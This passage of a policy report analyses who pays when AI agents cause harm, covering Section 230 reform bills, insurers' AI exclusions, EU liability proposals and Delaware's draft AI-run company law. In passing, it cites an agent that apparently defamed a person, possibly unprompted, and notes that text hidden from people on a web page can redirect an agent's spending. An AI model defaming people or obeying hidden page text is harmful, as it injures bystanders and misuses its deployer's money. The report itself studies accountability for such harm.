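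Each unsupervised agent costs society $200, the difference between its $1,800 benefit and the $2,000 of expected harm. Without liability, the platform earns $900 from that agent and has no reason to exclude it. If the platform has to pay the remaining $80,000 after an accident, it expects to lose $700 on the agent and would spend up to that much to exclude it. This is more than the $200 society would save, because the platform ignores what the careless deployer gains from taking part.

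The platform's loss equals society's loss if it pays $55,000 per accident, since $900 minus 2% of $55,000 is minus $200. Hua and Spier's formula gives the same figure:

platform's payment = d − s − (1 − g/b) × (t − s)

Here d is the harm of $100,000, and s is the $20,000 the deployer pays. The risk is g (0.5%) for careful deployers and b (2%) for careless ones. The payment at which both kinds of deployer would gain equally from joining is t, about $53,300. If deployers could pay more than t, the platform could drive the careless ones away just by raising its fee.

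A court would struggle to calculate the $55,000 figure in a real case because it would need to know what agents are worth to their deployers. The result is more useful as a warning that making the company pay every unpaid dollar can lead to wasteful checking.

The effect of liability also depends on whether victims chose to deal with the platform. A buyer like Maya can avoid a marketplace with a bad reputation, so the marketplace loses sales if it lets dangerous sellers in. Hua and Spier find that if buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers and take all the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and can make things worse. If buyers can't see how carefully it checks, some liability helps even when they understand the risks. Liability helps most when the harm falls on bystanders, as when an agent defames someone who has never visited the forum.

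In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics no longer justifies a broad liability shield for platforms, partly because companies can now monitor automatically. Their argument depends on cheap screening. In the example, strict liability leads the company to screen only if screening costs less than $800. If every check needed an expensive human reviewer, the company would skip the checks and pay damages, which would compensate the victim without making the agent safer.

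### Lawful posts and useful agents

A company that pays for leaving an unlawful post up, but not for deleting a lawful one, will delete too much. Suppose a complaint has a 5% chance of being justified, and ignoring a justified complaint would cost the company $50,000. The company then expects to lose $2,500 by leaving the post up, while the post might earn it a few cents. Deleting every post that draws such a complaint is the cheapest policy, even though 19 out of 20 of those posts are lawful. The EU Digital Services Act's requirements to give reasons and hear appeals make careless deletion more expensive, but probably not by thousands of dollars per post.

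In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit refused to make Section 230's protection depend on notice because it feared that companies liable for each message would severely restrict what people could post. Somebody had posted offensive advertisements about the Oklahoma City bombing with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and angry strangers called him. AOL removed posts when he complained, but new ones kept appearing. The ruling left Zeran without a claim against AOL, and an agent could now post such advertisements far faster than a person.

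Strict rules can also keep useful agents off a platform. A supervised agent in the example produces $1,000 of value and $500 of expected harm, so society is better off with it. If the platform owes the remaining $80,000 after an accident, it expects to pay $400 a year in damages for that agent. A forum that earns $50 per agent from advertising would ban it, but a platform that can charge a $900 fee would keep it. Hua and Spier add that a fee-charging platform loses revenue whenever it excludes a safe participant by mistake, which makes it less willing to check. The best level of liability may therefore be higher when screening is prone to error. Whether screening errors justify more or less liability depends a lot on how the platform makes money.

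### Evidence from FOSTA and copyright notices

In April 2018 the United States narrowed Section 230 through a law known as FOSTA, which exposed platforms to more claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate's vote in March, before anyone could sue under the new law. The Cato Institute, which opposes such laws, reports that other platforms removed sex education and discussions in which sex workers warned each other about dangerous clients, but it gives no count of the removals. Closing a whole section, as Craigslist did, is what the model predicts when a company earns little from a risky category.

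The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the law's first years in *Sex Trafficking*. It reviewed federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled platforms in the commercial sex market, visited some of those platforms, and searched for cases under the new provisions. It found that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once and that no court had awarded civil damages under the law's section on aggravated violations. Many operators had moved their platforms overseas, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence.

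The design can't isolate FOSTA's effect because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, in the same month. According to FEDagent's *GAO Releases Report on Online Sex Trafficking and Enforcement Actions*, GAO could not attribute the changes to either event alone. The lack of judgments doesn't prove that the law had no effect, since companies may have avoided suits by closing services.

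Two of these responses seem likely with agents. General services such as GitHub could ban machine accounts, as Craigslist dropped personal ads, and lose useful agents along with harmful ones. Small forums with few assets could move abroad. FOSTA is a poor guide to how large either effect would be, because it added criminal penalties and concerned material that most companies were happy to lose, whereas many of the same companies want to sell agents.

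Copyright law offers evidence on how reliable complaints to platforms are. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a hosting company can lose its safe harbour if it ignores a proper complaint. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield took a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. About 4% of the sampled requests targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, and about 28% had features that raised questions about their validity.

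Those figures cover requests, not removals, so they don't show how often Google deleted something lawful. They are relevant to agents because software generated most of the requests in bulk. Agents would make it just as easy to complain about defamation or privacy, probably with more errors, because a program can compare two songs more easily than it can tell whether an accusation is true.

The Cato Institute also cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups. Section 230 protects social media start-ups, while digital music start-ups operate under the stricter copyright regime. But music companies also have to buy expensive licences, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of liability rules.

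### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurance could give deployers with little money a reason to be careful, but they have little reason to buy it. Fair insurance for the unsupervised agent would cost $2,000 a year, and $1,600 of that would cover harm that a deployer with $20,000 would otherwise leave to his victims. Shavell (2005) considers two remedies, requiring people to have a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. A minimum of $100,000 would make the deployer supervise, but it would also exclude a student who could easily afford the $500 of expected harm from a well-supervised agent.

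Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can see whether the deployer supervises the agent. The insurer would then charge $500 for a supervised agent and $2,000 for an unsupervised one, and the deployer would supervise. If the insurer can't see this, it has to charge the same premium either way, so supervision saves the deployer nothing. Insurance would then make a deployer with $60,000 in assets less careful. He would supervise if uninsured, because his expected costs are $1,100 with supervision and $1,200 without it, but he would stop if he were fully insured at a fixed premium.

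American insurers usually don't know which models a customer runs, how the customer governs them or whether its claimed safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers also fear that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. According to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), older business policies often cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI".

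Insurers have started to end that arrangement. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley had proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Carrier Management (2026) says the exclusion also applies to a customer's failure to identify third parties' AI-generated content, which could matter to a platform full of agents. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general business policy that usually covers defamation.

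More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. A filing lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't show that it has done so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, an executive at Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms, according to an article republished by Carrier Management. By late August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) had cited 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force.

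CSIS warns that companies will avoid AI if they can't insure it. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh as saying that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". But an exclusion can also make some deployers more careful. The deployer with $60,000 starts supervising again once he loses his cover, because his own money is at stake. His victim is less likely to be harmed but can recover only $60,000. The exclusion doesn't change how the deployer with $20,000 behaves, and his victim can no longer recover the insurer's money.

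Deployers can't easily pass the loss to the model provider. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A small firm that spent $600 on the model in that period could recover at most $600 towards a $100,000 claim. Several providers promise to cover customers for intellectual property claims, but not for defamation or harm from an agent's independent actions.

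Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). These policies usually pay only after a security event such as a break-in. If a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent exposes customers' data while doing its job, there may be no intruder and no unauthorised access. The company could then suffer a large loss that its cyber policy doesn't cover, and if its general policy excludes AI, it would have no cover at all.

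A few specialist insurers now make cover depend on oversight. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI, and Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. This is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that can observe how much care its customer takes. CSIS puts the limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is more than enough for an accident like the one in the example. These products are for businesses, though, and an anonymous hobbyist running OpenClaw at home has no reason to buy one.

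## Proposed reforms and the oversight each would reward

Several proposals would change who pays when an agent does harm, and so who has a financial reason to supervise it. Most of their sponsors had chatbots, social networks or child abuse in mind, so the proposals' effect on agent platforms depends on wording meant for other problems.

Any American bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters must start again in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills, however, need 60 votes to get past determined opponents in the Senate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

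### Bills to remove or end Section 230

The US Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023) is a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would stop Section 230 from blocking a claim or criminal charge against a company if the underlying conduct involved the "use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service".

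The bill applies only when the service itself uses or provides the AI, so it would largely end the argument over *Bouck* but barely affect Moltbook. X could not rely on Section 230 for what Grok writes, nor Character.AI for what its characters say. Moltbook would normally stay protected for an outside agent's post, because the agent's deployer and model provider supplied the AI. But Meta owns Moltbook, so a claimant could argue that Meta "provided" the AI whenever an agent ran on one of Meta's models.

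Under the bill, the company running the AI would pay only if the victim proved defamation or some other existing legal wrong. The bill would therefore reward companies for testing their own models and correcting false output.

The bill could also discourage moderation. Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* argues that its poor drafting would cause trouble even for people who dislike both generative AI and Section 230. Suppose a forum uses a language model to screen agents' posts, and the model misses a defamatory one. The victim could argue that the forum's conduct "involves the use" of generative AI. The bill keeps the protection for removing posts in good faith, but not for leaving them up. In the earlier example, a company that screened for $300 a year could also face up to $800 in expected damages, while a company that never screened would keep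 its full immunity.

Supporters can reply that a small change, such as limiting the bill to content that the company's own AI generates, would solve this problem. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill expired in January 2025, and its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it. Both now support a broader bill.

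The US Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025 with four more senators from each party. It is still in committee.

Platform companies would pay most of the resulting damages. Some deployers would pay too, because repeal would remove the defence for a "user" whose agent reposts someone else's accusation. A less visible clause would delete the rule that stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments against online services when those judgments conflict with Section 230. A European judgment would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

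Repeal would not make companies liable for everything they host. American defamation law traditionally holds a distributor, such as a bookshop, liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. If courts applied that rule to GitHub, Shambaugh's complaint would matter in the United States much as it does in the EU. GitHub would have a reason to investigate complaints quickly, but little reason to look for harmful posts before anyone complained. Courts could instead treat a company that moderates heavily as a publisher, as the New York court treated Prodigy, and moderating would then increase its risk of liability.

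Experts warn that platforms would either remove too much content or stop moderating (The Washington Times, 2026). Both responses fit the economic reasoning above. The bill's sponsors argue that people harmed online should be able to sue companies (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). The two-year delay would also give Congress time to write a better rule.

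Supporters of a sunset want different rules, which is a problem for that plan. Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the House, introduced her own sunset bill in the same week because she thinks platforms remove too much. Her office's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) explains that she wants to protect the removal of "unlawful" material, but no longer the removal of anything a company finds "otherwise objectionable". If one person's agents posted the same lawful advertisement 900 times, a forum would no longer be protected for deleting the copies. If Congress could not choose between her approach and Durbin's within two years, full repeal would take effect.

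A narrower bill has come closer to passing. Hawley and Durbin's STOP CSAM Act would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that by mid-November the act was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. The act would reward a company for acting on warnings that agents were sharing abuse images, but it would not help victims of fraud or defamation.

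Mollenkamp also describes a companion bill that would stop companies from forcing children's claims over online harm into private arbitration. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told senators that a right to sue which ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name only". The point also applies to adults who use agent platforms, although a stranger who never accepted the platform's terms usually has not agreed to arbitrate.

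### Product liability and the White House framework

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat an AI system as a product and create a federal claim against its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer who substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would face similar liability. The bill counts injury to reputation and finances as harm, so it could cover more kinds of harm than the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

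A model provider can sometimes prevent harm much more cheaply than thousands of deployers. Suppose better training costs $1 million a year and cuts each unsupervised agent's chance of causing $100,000 of harm from 2% to 1.8%. The provider would save $200 in expected damages per agent, so the training would pay for itself once more than 5,000 agents ran on the model, but no single deployer would buy it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability to its business customers, such as OpenAI's cap of the previous 12 months' fees.

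A provider loses control of an open model once somebody downloads and changes it. Companies can also object that the bill treats words as defective products, which would threaten speech that the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* gives the sponsors a partial answer, because a missing age check or a failure to test the model does not express an idea. That answer is weaker when the alleged defect is that the model writes harsh criticism, so a claimant in MJ Rathbun's case would do better to focus on the model's tendency to invent facts.

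The Senate has not voted on the AI LEAD Act. Durbin retires in January, so Hawley will need another Democratic partner. Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar ideas in a much larger draft published in March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* explains that her draft would repeal Section 230, make developers and deployers share liability, and give individuals a right to sue. A victim could then sue the platform company, the model provider and the deployer together, so each would have a reason to watch the agent. They might also duplicate one another's work, since a second check on a post takes about as much work as the first but catches less.

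The White House wants to move liability in the opposite direction. In its legislative framework of March 2026, it asks Congress to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome and to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud. California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, would be at risk because it applies only to AI.

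The deployer would therefore bear more of the cost. This is easy to justify when somebody deliberately misuses a general-purpose model, since nobody expects the maker of a word processor to pay for a libellous letter. Companies would also avoid having to follow 50 different sets of rules. But the model provider would have less reason to make up for deployers who can't pay or can't be found.

The wording could also, oddly, protect a model provider when its customer was malicious but not when its model misbehaved unprompted. If MJ Rathbun's deployer ordered the attack on Shambaugh, a third party acted unlawfully and the provider would be protected. If the agent attacked without any order and the deployer had taken reasonable care, there may have been no unlawful conduct by a third party, which would leave the provider unprotected. That difference may be defensible as policy, but it would make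 every case depend on the deployer's private instructions.

In a February letter, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Senate leaders not to override state AI laws and create a "new shield for Big Tech" while families were still struggling with the old one. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June White House officials were negotiating to pass online safety laws for children, age verification and the NO FAKES Act in exchange for blocking state AI laws.

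The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and appearance. The bill classifies this right as intellectual property under Section 230, so the immunity that defeated the financial professionals in *Suddeth* would not block claims based on it. If an agent impersonated someone with a cloned voice, that person could sue a platform that ignored a proper notice. Free-speech groups object to the bill, and Congress has not enacted it.

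The largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. A promise to the government does not normally give a victim a right to sue, but a company that ignored its auditor's warning would look careless to a jury.

### European proposals

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive was aimed at careless deployers as well as careless developers. It would have left fault to national law but made one part of the claim easier to prove.

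A claimant would have to show that the defendant was at fault, for example for letting an agent publish without review. She would also have to show that this fault had probably influenced the AI's output and that the output had harmed her. If she succeeded, the court would presume that the fault had caused the output, and the defendant could try to disprove it. For AI that the law did not classify as high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

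The directive would have rewarded supervision because a deployer who kept good records and reviewed posts could have rebutted the presumption or shown they were not at fault. Since it followed national fault law, it could also have covered harm to reputation, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But the presumption would have applied to someone using AI for personal purposes only if they had materially interfered with its operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. MJ Rathbun's deployer would have argued that neither condition was met.

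Without a second liability directive, which critics considered unnecessary alongside the new product rules, each EU country sets its own rules for proving that a careless deployer caused an agent's act. Italy has already adopted its own decree on AI Act provisions concerning liability (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). A deployer whose agent harms people in several countries may therefore face several standards.

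The Digital Services Act is due for a full review by 17 November 2027. The review could clarify whether a deployer "requests" the storage of a post they never saw, and whether a platform that uses a ranking algorithm loses the hosting exemption after *Coyote*. It could also let the Commission designate a service based on how many people its agents can reach. The Commission has not proposed wording for any of these changes. This broader test for designation would cover dangerous small forums but also impose expensive audits on harmless ones, so the Commission would need some evidence of risk before using it.

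On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's law on unfair commercial practices towards consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly 20 new obligations in the proposal, which also covers addictive design and manipulative interfaces. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say the Act's ability to protect consumers in relation to AI agents still needs study.

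Sellers who break such rules would usually face fines, so the proposal would give shops a reason to remove deceptive designs. What counts as deception is less clear when only software reads the page. A countdown clock that pressures people may not affect an agent, but text hidden from people may redirect the agent's spending. The rules would not help Maya with her kettles, because her hotel buys as a business.

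### Identification, activity logs and insurance

To get compensation from a deployer, a victim must find the deployer, prove what happened and get the deployer to pay. Mandatory identification addresses the first step, mandatory logs the second and mandatory insurance the third.

Some identification rules already exist, such as a California law in force since 2019 that forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. But a label reading "automated account" satisfies that law without helping anyone find the deployer. A useful rule for victims would require each platform company to verify a deployer's identity, link it to all of that person's agents and release it only under a court order.

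Even a small increase in the victim's chance of finding the deployer could lead him to supervise his agent. In the earlier example, the deployer with $100,000 did not supervise when that chance was 50%. At 60% he would, because he would have $60,000 at stake, more than the roughly $53,300 that makes supervision worthwhile under strict liability. The rule would not change what the deployer with $20,000 does.

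The rule would harm anonymous speech. Someone may run an agent to publish evidence of corruption, and a company that stores their identity can leak it, as Moltbook did with email addresses. Keeping names sealed until a court has examined the claim reduces this danger but does not remove it. The people the rule is most needed for could also evade it most easily, by giving a stolen identity or moving to a foreign forum like 1F916.

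Logs help with proof. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but most agents that chat on forums or write code are not high-risk systems under the Act. A log for ordinary agents would need to record the deployer's instructions, each change to the personality file, the model used and each action on an outside service. Such a log would have shown whether MJ Rathbun's deployer or the agent wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md.

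A law requiring deployers to log their agents' actions needs a consequence for missing records, because a careless deployer has good reason to delete them. A court could presume carelessness if the deployer could not produce the records. Careful deployers would then gain from keeping them. Logs also contain private emails and passwords, so storing them all in one place would be dangerous. Each deployer could instead keep its own log and regularly send an outside service a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. This would prove tampering but would not stop an agent from writing a false entry in the first place.

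In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators would have had to insure against this liability. The Commission did not adopt the plan. Ordinary forum agents would probably not have counted as high-risk.

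Compulsory insurance would encourage customers to supervise their agents only if insurers could check that they did. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September, may eventually help. According to Lau and colleagues, these laws set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and an insurer could ask a customer for a report from either. An audit would cost far too much for a student with one agent, so a mandate would need an exemption for small risks or a cheap standard policy, perhaps sold by the platform with the account.

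### Delaware's company run by an agent

Delaware's draft law combines requirements for records, identification and minimum capital in a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company, and a single person or corporation would own it. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) compares the idea with a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna already sets prices and hires staff.

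The state's AI committee published the draft in June, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer, was its main author. No legislator had introduced it by 19 November, but Spotlight Delaware expects one to do so in 2027. Passing it would require the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. In October James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

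**Admission.** The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would confine these companies to a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with relaxed rules. Only a Delaware company or similar entity could apply. It would have to describe the risks, submit plans for testing and shutting down, swear that it can switch the agent off, and list the state rules it wants waived. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it, and criminal and consumer-protection laws would always apply.

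A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would normally decide on an application within 30 days. It must consider whether the plan protects a "counterparty" (an entity that does business with the AIC) if the test fails. The applicant must also describe risks to other people, but the approval standard does not require a plan to protect them. Each test could last up to 24 months.

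**Capital.** The owner must put in enough cash for the AIC to pay its debts, have enough capital for its business, keep its assets above its liabilities (including possible future ones) by more than a minimum amount, and hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Insurance is optional.

The agent must document every action it takes in a signed log. The owner must keep business records for at least two years after the test, and the state can inspect them, but the public can't because the draft exempts records submitted to the state from freedom-of-information requests. A victim could still demand the records in a lawsuit. However, some claims against a dissolved AIC remain possible until three years after it publishes a notice, so the owner may have lawfully destroyed the records by the time somebody sues.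 An independent copy of the log would also be better evidence, since the agent writes the log itself.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose the owner's name, contact details and registration number, explain the liability shield, and state when the test will end. It must also explain that Delaware does not endorse the business and that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute over the transaction. These disclosures go only to entities, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. Maya would receive them if a company owned her hotel, but the baker whom an agent defamed would not.

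**Loss of limited liability.** The owner normally risks only the money in the AIC. If the AIC lacked adequate capital when the harm occurred, a claimant could argue that it was merely the owner's instrument or agent, but would have to prove it. Even if the AIC has enough capital, the owner is liable for using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. The draft defines "wilful" to include an owner who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. The owner is also liable for allowing business that they knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's declared purpose.

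Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, presents the plan as a way to help victims. He told a June meeting that agents were already making transactions and that no one was clearly accountable when things went wrong. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the attraction for companies was the liability shield, as with any limited liability company. Both are accurate, and which matters more depends on whom the victim could have sued without the new law.

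The victim gains if the deployer would otherwise have used an ordinary limited liability company, which today can own an agent with almost no money and no duty to record the agent's actions. The AIC would have some cash, a named owner and an address for legal papers. The draft also presumes that the AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can derive, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. That would help in cases like Maya's if only software handled the order.

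A victim who could otherwise have sued a rich deployer personally may be worse off. Suppose the deployer has $500,000 and would supervise the agent to protect that money. If the deployer moves the agent into an AIC with $30,000, leaving the agent unsupervised costs $600 in expected damages, while supervising it costs $950 in total. The deployer therefore stops supervising. In this example, the AIC would need more than about $53,300 to restore the incentive, so the minimum the Secretary of State sets could matter more than anything else in the draft.

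The draft has two provisions that could reduce this problem. One preserves liability under other laws for the owner's own conduct, so a victim could still argue that the owner chose or configured the agent carelessly. The owner would reply that the law made the agent the manager, and that there is no point in having an agent run a company if the owner must approve each decision.

The other provision could nearly abolish the shield. The owner must add capital "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately funded, and a creditor can enforce that duty. If the minimum is $50,000 and a court orders an AIC with $60,000 to pay a victim $100,000, the AIC would need more than $150,000 to pay the award and still meet the capital rule. The owner would therefore have to add over $90,000. But another section frees the owner from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court might reconcile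 the two by requiring new capital only while the AIC continues to trade, but the legislature should settle this before passing the bill, because it determines whether the victim receives $60,000 or the full award.

Even the $60,000 might shrink, because the AIC must reimburse many legal costs the owner incurs as its member, and the state's $1,000 annual tax takes priority over other debts if the AIC is insolvent. The plan would still improve on an empty shell company if the minimum capital were high enough. It would not affect somebody like MJ Rathbun's deployer, who had no reason to apply for a licence and did not use a company.

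### The proposals compared

The table assumes that companies and deployers respond only to their own expected costs. The trigger is the event that makes somebody pay.

| Proposal | Who pays | Trigger | Oversight rewarded | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (expired) | Company whose service uses or provides the AI | An existing legal wrong involving that AI | Testing and correcting its own model | Outside agents' posts; may discourage screening with AI |
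| Repeal of Section 230 | Mainly the platform company | An existing legal wrong, often after a complaint | Fast removal, including of lawful posts | Harm that is complete before anyone complains |
| STOP CSAM Act | Platform company | Intentional, knowing or reckless help with child sexual exploitation | Acting on warning signs of abuse | All other kinds of harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Model provider, sometimes the deployer | A defect, careless design or poor warning | Safer training and testing before release | Models that users download and alter |
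| White House framework | Deployer, with less liability for the developer | The deployer's unlawful conduct | Supervision by deployers with enough to lose | Deployers who can't pay or whom nobody can find |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Careless deployer or developer | Proven fault, with help in proving causation | Reviewing posts and keeping evidence of care | Unidentified deployers and many hobbyists |
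| Mandatory identification | Deployer | An existing legal wrong | Supervision by deployers with enough to lose | Deployers with little money; false identities |
| Mandatory logs | Whoever the records show to be at fault | An existing legal wrong | Careful instructions and documented checks | No money for victims; false entries |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, funded by deployers' premiums | A liability that the policy covers | Supervision that the insurer can verify | Deployers who ignore the mandate; care that insurers can't see |
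| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, and its owner in some cases | The AIC's debts and legal wrongs | Keeping capital and records, and staying within the declared purpose | Large losses if the minimum capital is low; deployers who never apply |
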